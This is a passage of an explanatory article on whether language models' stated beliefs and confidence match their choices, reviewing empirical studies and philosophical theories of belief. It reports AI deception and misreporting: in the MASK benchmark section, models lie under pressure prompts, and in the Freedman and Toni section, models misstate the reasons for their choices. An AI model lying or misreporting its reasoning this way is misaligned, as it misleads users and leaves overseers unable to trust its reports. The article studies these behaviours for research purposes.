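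A shifted threshold is not necessarily irrational. Smolin and Wilder note that a reluctance to bet could be risk aversion. They conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, because their choices under every framing vary with the same hidden number. They add that these models may not hold their beliefs as probabilities. If so, a weak model that says "15%" thinks the disease is more likely than when it says "5%", but we can't tell from its answer which bets it will accept.

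### Why the two studies disagree

| | Pal and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation | From Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Tasks | Betting on future events, searching, answering a doubtful user | Deciding about a patient, a player or an experiment |
| Source of the belief | One reading of confidence at a time | A number inferred from several responses |
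| Standard for the choice | The right side and size of a bet, or the right order | How well an observer can predict it |

No model appears in both studies, so the newer models' better results could come from the models or from the test. Weaker models did worse on the same prompts in Smolin and Wilder's results, which suggests that the model matters. The test must matter too, because GPT-4o did well when a user challenged it and badly when it had to bet.

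How well a model's choices match its answers can depend heavily on the standard used. Suppose a model acts on its credence but always states a probability 15 points higher. Its answers and choices move together perfectly, so an observer who had learned this habit could predict its bets from its answers. But it would fail a betting test that takes each answer literally whenever the market price fell between its credence and its stated probability. If its credence was equally likely to be anywhere from 20 points below the price to 20 points above, this would happen on 37.5% of questions, leaving a match rate of 62.5%. Market prices make the test especially hard because they are often close to a well-informed model's credence.

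Newer models' choices can also conflict with their stated confidence under a strict test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost the number of points stated in the prompt. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. At 80%, answering would lose it 1.2 points on average. But the models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, the choice was the one implied by the model's stated confidence 40% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 26% for GPT-5-mini and 18% for DeepSeek V3.2. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

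If a model always answers, its match rate is the share of questions on which it states enough confidence to justify answering, so an overconfident model looks more consistent than a modest one. Still, DeepSeek V3.2 was also one of Smolin and Wilder's nine models, and their thresholds never rose above 33.3%. A model could handle those thresholds well yet rarely decline to answer when the threshold is 91%.

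Models' choices match their stated confidence better under a looser standard, which requires only that higher confidence go with a greater willingness to act on an answer. Kumaran (2026) applied this standard in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Models answered a question and rated their confidence without being told that a decision would follow. Each model later saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know". In all eight combinations of four models and two sets of questions, ratings on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The difference was between 0.05 and 0.26 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. GPT-4o, an older model, was one of the four, so its stated confidence can be a useful guide to one kind of choice even though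 it often bets against its forecasts. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern.

The length of the task may also matter. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and left longer tasks to future research. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested two of the same models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, in games against other players. The models often failed to choose the move with the highest expected payoff given the beliefs they reported. In the repeated games, the prompt asked only for the letter of a move, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning first. In one sample game, the history shows the player choosing move A at least twice, which no belief about the opponent could justify because move B has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

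As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either study on the other's models. In the closest later work, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different task, in which the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door. In three cases they chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. They also asked it about the grid at intermediate points in its reasoning, while tracking which move it favoured. The favoured move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in the correctness of any of its reports about the grid.

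## What makes a language model's answers and choices come apart?

An unusual preference probably doesn't explain why a model reports a wall and then walks into it. Differences between decision thresholds explain some mismatches, as with the agent that expects a dry day but takes a light umbrella anyway. Others seem to come from how developers train language models and how experimenters question them. Researchers have mostly tested these causes separately and on different models, so their relative importance is unclear.

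### Training a model to speak and training it to act

After a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of good replies. If the examples cover what to say about a subject but not what to do, the model's answers may change while its choices stay the same.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for mismatches between models' answers and choices using 1,225 pairs of questions. In each pair, a "word" question asks for the model's view, and a "deed" question puts it in a situation and asks what it will do. In one pair, the word question asks whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate. In the deed question, the model is a summer camp counsellor who can organise either an obstacle course that tests the children individually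 or outdoor challenges that they must tackle together. If the model recommends co-operation but picks the obstacle course, its answer and its choice do not match.

GPT-4 Turbo's replies disagreed on 24% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 34% and Llama 2 7B Chat's on 51%. Random replies would disagree on 50%. Asking models to explain the belief behind their choice before making it reduced disagreement by three or four percentage points in three models and increased it in two.

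Xu and colleagues then trained several small models to reverse their answers to only the word questions or only the deed questions. The trained answers changed far more often than the untrained ones, though both should have reversed if they came from the same view of co-operation. In some pairs, the word and deed answers had disagreed before training, and reversing one would have made them agree if the other had stayed the same. Instead, the untrained answer reversed too, so the pair still disagreed.

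The researchers suspect that a model's answers and choices draw on separately stored knowledge. A simpler possibility is that training taught the models which reply to give to a certain kind of question but hardly changed their views. Broader training carried over better. When Xu and colleagues added newly written situations that matched the questions, Mistral 7B Instruct's agreement rose to 86%, compared with 71% when they only repeated the original questions and 74% when they reworded them. Two other models improved by 7 and 10 points.

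Xu and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning makes the inconsistency worse, but their evidence for this is weak. It comes from a second score, which compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two options in each question. When these probabilities are close to 50%, the score is high even if the model's answers disagree. For example, a model that gives co-operation a probability of 55% in the word question and 45% in the deed question scores about 0.99 out of 1, although its most likely answers differ. Fine-tuned models usually give probabilities further from 50%, so their disagreements lower the score more. The plain rate of agreement was higher after fine-tuning in three of the five models tested both before and after.

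All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. About 92% of the pairs concern opinions or values, and somebody can think that co-operation matters more and still set up an obstacle course for one afternoon. Only 101 pairs, based on an economics textbook, test factual knowledge. In one of them, the first question is whether GDP counts final or intermediate goods, and the second is how much a $20,000 car adds to GDP if its maker bought the tyres for $400 and the CD player for $500. The answer is $20,000, because the price of the car already includes the parts. A model that gives the right definition but adds the parts has failed to apply it. GPT-4 Turbo's replies disagreed on 21% of the economics pairs.

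### Pressure on the answer

A model may also give a false answer because the prompt gives it a reason to. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking models about the same fact with and without such a reason. One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each proposition, people wrote a pressure prompt that makes the truth inconvenient, for example by asking the model to draft a press statement or a grant proposal.

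The researchers also asked the model the question neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they added two indirect questions about related details. If the replies conflicted, they recorded the model as having no belief and did not count its statement as a lie. Otherwise, they counted a lie whenever the model's statement under pressure clearly contradicted its neutral answers. Another language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

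The full set has 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of them, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lowest of ten models listed, on 26.6%. The other replies were not all honest, because they included evasive ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer models. They also don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the prompts to draw out lies.

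Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate when asked neutrally (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60), so ignorance doesn't explain the lies. The wording of the prompt also affects honesty. Adding a general instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by about 12 percentage points and that of the 13B version by about 9.

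A mismatch may not always be a lie. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, a liar must intend somebody to believe the false statement. They built this intention into the scenarios but did not test for it directly. As a partial check, they asked GPT-4o to step out of its role after replying and say whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their scoring in 83.6% of cases. Some scenarios also test beliefs that the model is supposed to take from the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt, one of which gives the model the facts privately and encourages it to tell the user something else. Prompts of this kind have no neutral question, so the experimenter has to assume that the model believes what the prompt has told it.

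MASK compares two answers, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model acts on its beliefs. But it shows how an experimenter could get a misleading mismatch by asking at the wrong moment. A model instructed to sell umbrellas might tell a customer that rain is likely, then bet on a dry day. If it puts the chance of rain at 10% when asked neutrally, its bet agrees with that answer, and only the sales pitch conflicts with it.

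### Playing a character

Many pressure prompts give the model a role, and playing a role can produce mismatches between its answers and choices even when there is no reason to lie. Social scientists sometimes use language models in place of human participants in experiments because they are cheaper. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's behavior in such a role matches its own prediction of how that kind of person would behave.

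The researchers used the trust game, in which the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenter triples this amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked each model to rank groups of people, such as age groups, by how trusting they would be or how much they would send. The model then played 50 characters who differed in age, education, personality and other traits, and the researchers ranked the groups by what their members had sent. A rank correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

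The results varied widely between traits. When the models predicted dollar amounts, all three correctly ranked the levels of openness to experience by how much their characters would send, but their rankings by highest degree had correlations between −0.60 and −0.10. The models also greatly overestimated how much openness would affect the amount sent. The correlations are crude because a trait with only two values can produce only 1 or −1 unless the groups tie. Describing the game before asking for the ranking did not reliably improve the match between the rankings and the characters' behavior.

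One possible cause is that the model's ranking is missing from its context window when it plays the character. The researchers tested this by adding a ranking to the role-play prompt, either the model's own or an altered version of it.

| Ranking in the role-play prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
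| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The numbers are correlations between the characters' conduct and the ranking in the prompt. The first row instead uses the ranking the model had given earlier. Both Llama models followed their own ranking much more closely when reminded of it, which suggests that they had not been using it before. But they did not follow just any ranking in the prompt, and Gemma followed its own ranking less closely with the reminder. The experiment covered only three models and used a coarse measure, so repeating it could easily produce a different pattern.

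The models were also poor at predicting how they would play a particular character over several rounds. The second player was predictable because it returned a fixed amount each round, but in most pairings of model and second player, the forecasts were still less accurate for later rounds.

In these mismatches, the model's answer describes how a certain kind of person behaves, and its choice is an attempt to play that person. An actor can know that misers keep their money and still play one badly. This differs from leaving your umbrella at home when you believe it is raining, because there the belief and the choice are both your own. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length might do better, but they did not test any.

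### Different reasoning in different instances

Separate instances of a model may also reason their way to different views of the same case. Smolin and Wilder found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage of reasoning preceded the answer. Answers that followed the same passage could still differ, because the prompt for these passages asked the model to reason about the case (for example, how likely a player was to be the werewolf) without settling on a number.

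An invented example shows what this does to the match between answers and choices. Suppose a model's stated probability that a patient has a disease averages 45%. The average for a given passage of reasoning typically lies about 10 percentage points above or below that (a standard deviation of 10 points), and single answers scatter around their passage's average by the same amount. The passages then account for half of the variance. If the decision threshold is 40% and the averages follow a bell curve, about 31% of passages will leave the model below the threshold. Two instances that reason separately will end up on opposite sides of it about 43% of the time:

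2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43

Each instance of a language model may act perfectly on its own reasoning. The same arithmetic applies to the people in Wolff and Folli's model, who draw a new probability each time they are asked. A doctor who asks for a probability in one conversation and a recommendation in another therefore learns only roughly what probability the recommendation is based on.

The problem is worst when the average is close to the threshold. If the average were 90% in this example, almost no passage would put the model below the threshold. Smolin and Wilder also found that answers given after one passage usually still helped predict choices made after another, so instances of the same model tend to have similar views. Neither of the two models in this experiment was among the strongest they tested.

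Differences in the reasoning a model writes for each question can't account for all mismatches. In their main test, Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single letter with no explanation. The models still gave conflicting replies to the two questions, even though they wrote no reasoning for either.

### Wrong reports of reasons

When a model's choice doesn't match its answer, its explanation of the choice may be wrong too. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared the reasons that models gave with the reasons their choices implied. In one set of problems, a model chose which of two drugs would do patients the most good over five years, based on whether each drug's efficacy, safety, durability and adherence were low, medium or high. The model also named the attribute that had mattered most. Other problems concerned public policies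 and software.

The researchers inferred what drove the choices by fitting a formula to thousands of them. It gives each attribute a weight and multiplies this by the difference between the two drugs. Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on durability, and drug B is two levels better on safety. The score in favour of A is then:

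(2 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) − (0.8 × 2) = 1.4

This means an 80% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes the most in favour of A, so it is the inferred driver. If a model chose A but named durability as the driver, that would count as a mismatch.

For four families of models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 14B, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. The attribute that the model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice 61.0% of the time. Asking the same model in a fresh context window to score how decisive each attribute was gave a similar rate, 61.3%. The models were not naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the label's border, models named it in no more than 0.3% of cases.

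The gap between 80.4% and 61.0% makes the reports look worse than they are. The inferred driver always favours the drug that the formula predicts, so when the formula predicts the wrong drug, a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice can't match the inferred driver. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was 61.0/80.4, or about 76%. Some of the other mismatches were near-ties. In a separate analysis based on the drug the model actually chose, named and inferred attributes differed in 42% of the closest quarter of cases and 11% of the quarter with the clearest driver.

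Even so, the inferred attribute often explained the model's choice better than the one the model named. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the two attributes differed and removed one of them from the prompt. Removing the inferred attribute changed the model's choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the named one. Extended reasoning improved the match between named and inferred attributes in three of the four model families. The exception was Ministral, where the comparison was between two separately trained versions.

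This experiment tests whether models correctly report the reasons for their choices. Its findings mean that a model's own explanation of a mismatch between its answers and choices is weak evidence of the cause. They don't show that models misreport what they take to be true, because the prompt listed each drug's efficacy and the models didn't have to judge any uncertain fact about it. Similarly, an agent can correctly say that it is raining, take an umbrella because of the rain, and then wrongly say that it took the umbrella out of habit.

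### Choosing words by their probability

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some incoherence is unavoidable because of how language models produce text. An agent in decision theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility, whereas the software that runs a language model chooses words by how likely they are to come next.

Suppose a model is unsure which of three weather forecasts is right. Assume that it can't both rain and snow, and that the probabilities of the model's possible replies follow its confidence in the forecasts.

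| | Confidence | Rain | Snow | Rain or snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest reply | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the software always picks the most likely reply, the model will give rain a 30% chance and snow 40%, but "rain or snow" only 30%. The last two forecasts give different chances for rain and for snow but the same chance for the two combined, so on that question their shared answer outweighs the first forecast's. A model that traded tickets paying $100 each at these prices would buy one on rain and one on snow for $70 in total, sell one on "rain or snow" for $30, and lose $40 whatever the weather. A person with the same doubts could avoid this loss by averaging the forecasts.

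Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking umbrella, raincoat, neither, from best to worst, and 0.2 to each of these: raincoat, neither, umbrella; neither, umbrella, raincoat; and neither, raincoat, umbrella. If it always gives the most likely answer when comparing two options, it will choose the umbrella over the raincoat, the raincoat over neither, and neither over the umbrella, because each of those preferences has a probability of 0.6. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with.

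Sampling replies instead of taking the most likely one makes the model even less consistent, because separate draws for the answer and the choice can disagree by chance. This part of the argument bears most directly on mismatches between answers and choices. The incoherent forecaster in the table contradicts itself, but it acts on its answers when it trades at its stated prices.

Goldstein's conclusion assumes that the probabilities of a model's replies follow from consistent probabilities for the propositions they express, and that the model remains unsure what to reply. If it gave the first forecast a probability above 0.5, the most likely replies would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which are coherent. A model could also average the forecasts itself and give the reply "21%" a probability close to 1.

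Goldstein replies that training works against such certainty, because a good predictor of human text must allow for the many ways people might continue it. This argument is more convincing for a model that answers immediately than for one that reasons first, because once a model has written out a calculation that ends in 21%, there is little doubt about the next number. GPT-4o and two Gemini models always placed the ideal bet on Pal and colleagues' fair coin, so choosing words by probability doesn't prevent a model from working out which bet is best.

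Goldstein accepts that the problem can disappear within a single conversation. A model that has already written "30%" for rain and "40%" for snow can use those numbers to work out the chance of either. The argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate context windows, as they are in most experiments on models' beliefs.

It also leaves open how often models will be incoherent in practice, which Goldstein says is hard to estimate for actions. Smolin and Wilder sampled every response at temperature 1 in their main test, mostly without shared reasoning, but an observer could still predict the strongest models' decisions well from their stated probabilities.

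## Does the choice or the answer show what the agent believes?

Knowing why an agent's answer conflicts with its choice doesn't settle which of them reflects its belief. Suppose an agent looks out of the window and sincerely says "It's raining." It wants to stay dry and knows that a light umbrella is hanging by the door, but it walks out past the umbrella and gets wet. Philosophers disagree about whether it believed that it was raining, because they disagree about what a belief is.

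### Belief as a guide to action

Some philosophers would say that an agent that predicts rain but leaves its umbrella behind does not believe its prediction, because they take a belief to be something an agent acts on. In 1932 R. B. Braithwaite proposed that someone who believes a proposition has it in mind and is disposed to act as if it were true. Robert Stalnaker's definition in *Inquiry* (1984), which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) quote in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also includes desire. An agent believes p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires in a world where p and its other beliefs were true. Without an umbrella, an agent that wants to stay dry would tend to do so only if it were not raining, so this agent has acted as if it believes the day is dry.

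A disposition is a tendency, though, so one lapse doesn't prove that an agent lacks it. The evidence is much stronger if the agent leaves its umbrella behind on most wet mornings.

Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view by pointing out that animals and very young children have beliefs without having a language. A dog that keeps off thin ice believes that walking on it is dangerous, though it has no sentence to assent to. As Richard explains in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (2013), Marcus therefore rejected the view that belief is inward assent to a sentence. On her account, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to behave in ways that would be appropriate if it were raining, given one's situation, wants and needs. These include saying "It's raining" and taking an umbrella. *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies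 this idea to psychiatry and treats a patient's utterances as verbal actions. The question "Are delusions beliefs?" then becomes whether the patient genuinely believes what she says.

Marcus also thought of rationality as behaviour that fits together. A woman who says she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational, even if she has made no mistake in logic. The same is true of the agent at the door.

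According to Marcus, someone who sincerely says that 3 × 17 is 61 does not believe it, because beliefs guide people towards their goals and nobody can reach a goal by relying on something impossible. Richard disagrees, and offers a counterexample that doesn't involve language. In Aesop's fable, a dog crossing a stream on a plank with a piece of meat sees its own reflection and snaps at the other dog's meat. Richard imagines that the dog first puts its own meat down on the plank, planning to fetch the other piece and carry both. The plan is impossible because there is only one piece, but the dog's behaviour makes sense only if it believes the plan will work. Richard concludes that dispositions to behave help to explain belief but do not define it.

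Desires cause a more serious problem for the action-first view. Chisholm and Geach objected that no behaviour follows from a belief alone, and their point can be made exact for choices like whether to carry an umbrella. If we swap an agent's credences in rain and in a dry day, and also swap each option's utilities in the two kinds of weather, every expected utility stays the same. So for every agent there is a possible agent with the opposite view of the weather and the opposite desires who makes the same choices. Suppose carrying the umbrella has a utility of −1 and getting wet has a utility of −5. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain takes the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of −4.5. An agent with a credence of 0.1 in rain also takes it if, for that agent, being without an umbrella has a utility of −5 on a dry day and 0 in rain.

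Stalnaker replied by adding that, in normal conditions, an agent's beliefs must also depend on the facts they are about. The mirror agent does not meet this requirement, because its credence in rain would have to fall whenever it saw rain. But the requirement also weakens the case against the agent at the door. That agent has good eyes and has just looked at the rain, which is how people normally come to believe that it is raining.

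The story also assumes that the agent wants to stay dry. An observer would usually have to ask the agent to know this. An observer who believes what the agent says about its wants needs a special reason to reject what it says about the weather.

Some beliefs hardly show in action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples of an American who never travels but believes that there is at least one church in Nice, and a Muscovite who privately condemned Stalin's purges in 1937. A defender of the action-first view can describe how the American would act in Nice and how the Muscovite would act if the political climate changed. In practice, though, the easiest way to find out whether the American believes there is a church in Nice is to ask.

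### Belief as sincere assent

In "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979), Saul Kripke stated the assumption behind asking an agent what it believes. If a normal English speaker reflects and then sincerely assents to a sentence, the speaker believes what the sentence says. A normal speaker uses words as other English speakers do, reflection guards against slips, and sincerity rules out lies. Kripke also gave a stronger version for speakers who are not reticent, in which a person believes something if and only if they are disposed to assent to it in this way. By either version, the agent that walked past its umbrella believed that it was raining.

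An answer has one clear advantage over a choice as evidence of belief, because it specifies the proposition by itself. Carrying an umbrella shows something about whether the agent expects rain only after an observer has worked out what the agent wants.

Kripke used his principle to create a puzzle. Pierre grows up in France, hears how lovely London is and sincerely says "Londres est jolie." He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and sincerely says "London is not pretty." He doesn't know that Londres and London are the same city. By Kripke's principle and a translation of the French, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, although he has made no mistake in logic. His choices don't resolve the puzzle, because he might save up for a holiday in "Londres" while looking for a way out of London. An experimenter who asked about the city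 under one name and offered a choice under the other would find a mismatch between his answer and his choice that came from the wording.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that people answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than searching their own minds. A person asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" thinks about the same things as they would if asked whether there will be one. Richard Moran developed the point in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), contrasting a person who settles what they believe by considering the reasons with one who learns about their own belief from evidence, as they might from a therapist.

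If Evans and Moran are right, an answer to "Do you think it is raining?" may state a judgement the agent has just made rather than report a belief it already had. Most people would have no view on whether their town has more umbrellas than bicycles until they were asked and worked one out, so their answer couldn't explain anything they did earlier. It might explain what they do next, because they formed the view in answering. A judgement can also fade, as when an agent judges at the window that it is raining but may be thinking about the bus by the time it reaches the door. Kripke's principle covers the moment of assent but doesn't specify how long the belief lasts.

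Evans's point also raises a problem for the action-first view. If the agent doesn't believe that it is raining, it could truthfully say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that such sentences sound absurd. Evans can explain why nobody says them, because the agent would look at the weather to answer both whether it is raining and whether it believes that it is. An action-first philosopher can reply that an absurd thing to say may still be true, and that people are sometimes wrong about what they believe. That reply seems reasonable for a belief that somebody has reason to hide from themselves, but it is hard to accept for a belief about the weather.

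### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

An agent's answer can be sincere and stay the same for years yet have little effect on what the agent does. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with complete conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them makes a good point, and this affects how she grades. She would need more evidence of ability from a black applicant for an office job than from a white one. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

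Some philosophers, including Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler, take Juliet's answer to show what she believes. They hold that belief belongs with the thoughtful responses that change when the evidence changes, and Gendler assigns habits and automatic reactions to a separate kind of state. Schwitzgebel replies that the division is too neat. Habits can respond to evidence, since a person who starts using a different car park may turn the right way out of the office the next day without thinking about it. Considered judgements can also resist evidence. Juliet's egalitarianism is part of her politics, and many people like her would be slow to give it up if good evidence went against it.

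David Hunter judges what someone like Juliet believes by what she does. He would say that she has a belief she rejects, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish not to want it. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view, since Juliet's grading affects her students more than her opinions do. But the view leaves out which side she would take in an argument, how she reasons when she has time, and how she judges the evidence.

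Schwitzgebel himself thinks that a belief is a cluster of dispositions, including dispositions to speak, act, reason and feel. Someone can have some of them without the others, and no sharp line separates having enough from having too few. Juliet is therefore an in-between case, and it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares her with his computer, which hardly ever crashes except after he has printed something. The question "Is it stable?" has no good general answer, but he can say "yes" to his son, who wants to play games on an aeroplane, and "no" to a friend who needs to print a dissertation.

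The verdict in the umbrella case also depends on who is asking. A neighbour about to hang out washing can rely on the agent's belief that it is raining, but someone deciding whether to have a towel ready should not rely on it.

Being in between is different from being unsure. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain would say "I don't know", but Juliet would never say that about equality. A single number can't represent her, because she is near one end of the scale when she argues and nearer the other when she marks essays.

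The agent at the door may be nearer to or further from full belief, depending on what else it does. Schwitzgebel's closest example is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, and the next day drives towards it. When he sees the bridge, he remembers. An observer might excuse this as absent-mindedness and still say that Ben believes the bridge is closed, just as a skater can know that the ice is thin but fail to warn another skater because the sun is in his eyes. But Ben does the same thing again the following day. If observers could excuse every failure, they could credit anyone with any belief. Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting an excuse when accepting it would make the description of the person's belief useless for predicting what the person will do.

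Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, dispute Schwitzgebel's claim that the cluster view deals with in-between cases better than its rivals do. Many philosophers think that a belief is a representation that the mind stores and uses. Schwitzgebel points out that such a representation may play only part of its usual role, so these philosophers can also accept in-between cases. Another possible objection is that the cluster view describes Juliet without explaining her, because a list of the situations in which she does and doesn't act like an egalitarian doesn't explain why she acts differently in them. Schwitzgebel defends the view on practical grounds. He thinks there are only better and worse ways of describing people for our purposes, and that a detailed list serves those purposes better than a misleading "yes" when we ask whether someone has a belief.

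### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationists hold that an agent has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of it assigns, and that its speech is part of the behaviour to explain. In 1974 David Lewis imagined knowing everything about a man as a physical system and having to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Donald Davidson had earlier set a harder version of this task, in which the interpreter may use only the man's behaviour.

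According to Daniel Dennett, to have a belief is to show a pattern of behaviour that can be predicted by attributing that belief. Physics is enough to predict a diver's path through the air, and knowing what hearts are for is enough to predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Neither is much use for predicting that a woman will board up her windows, buy tinned food and telephone her sister. Attributing to her the belief that a hurricane is coming makes sense of all three actions.

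The agent at the door may have believed it was raining, wanted to stay dry and forgotten the umbrella. This interpretation explains the glance out of the window, the remark and the walk by assuming one lapse of attention. If the agent instead believed the day was dry, its sincere remark was a mistake about its own mind. The first interpretation fits better, unless the agent behaves like this all the time. If it says "It's raining" under every grey sky and goes out unprotected, perhaps it uses "raining" to mean "cloudy".

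When two interpretations are equally good, Dennett and Davidson accept that there may be no fact about which is correct. Critics find this hard to accept, because it seems that the agent either had the belief about rain or did not. They also object that, on this view, a good enough chess computer would have beliefs, since the easiest way to predict its moves is to suppose that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett accepts that it would. He compares beliefs to the equator, which lets people say true things about where countries are even though it is not a physical line.

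The verdicts of the four views differ more clearly when the story changes.

| | It feels the rain, groans and goes back for the umbrella | It says "It's raining" every wet morning, leaves the umbrella and is surprised to get wet | It takes the umbrella in rain and never mentions the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action first | believes it is raining | doesn't believe it | believes it |
| Sincere assent | believes it | believes it | no verdict from Kripke's weaker principle |
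| Cluster of dispositions | believes it, with an excuse | in between | believes it for most purposes |
| Best interpretation | believes it and forgot | may not mean rain by "raining" | believes it |

The views really disagree only in the middle column. To decide between them, an experimenter would need many observations of one agent, including what surprises it and how it uses words in other settings. Most tests of choices and answers record neither.

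### Actions made of text

Applying an action-first view to a language model requires deciding what counts as one of its actions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text is enough, because a person whose whole life took place through a keyboard could still have beliefs and desires. Some models also control machines. In 2023 Google connected one to a robot arm that could pick out a bag of crisps when asked. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues of a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals if it had already played the responder.

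Programs that write software provide better evidence. They break a task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when a test fails. A natural explanation is that they act on what they take to be true of the code. Goldstein and Levinstein are still cautious because the user supplies the goal, the program usually starts each session with no memory of the last, and its tendencies may be a patchwork from different stages of training.

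They consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. Or a model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Its unstable answers would then be evidence that it lies, not that it has no beliefs.

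These replies explain a mismatch between choice and answer differently. If each conversation is a separate agent, a mismatch between an answer in one context window and a choice in another is a disagreement, as between two people with the same education. If the model is lying, the mismatch belongs to one agent, and its answers are poor evidence of what it believes. Lying, like unusual desires, could explain any pattern of answers, so this explanation is testable only when somebody specifies what would please the user and checks whether the answers follow that. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence is unclear on whether models have stable dispositions to act. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also approach chatbots as interpretationists in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025).

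In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. This definition leaves open whether the system really believes p. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, which fits the suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent.

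Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the idea covers too much. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, turned what people typed into questions, so an observer could say that it had a quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs. Quasi-beliefs may still be enough for the narrower purpose of comparing choices with answers. ELIZA had no options whose value depended on whether it was raining, and its replies would not have shifted with the evidence for rain, so nobody could have tested whether its choices tracked its answers.

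### Taking a model at its word

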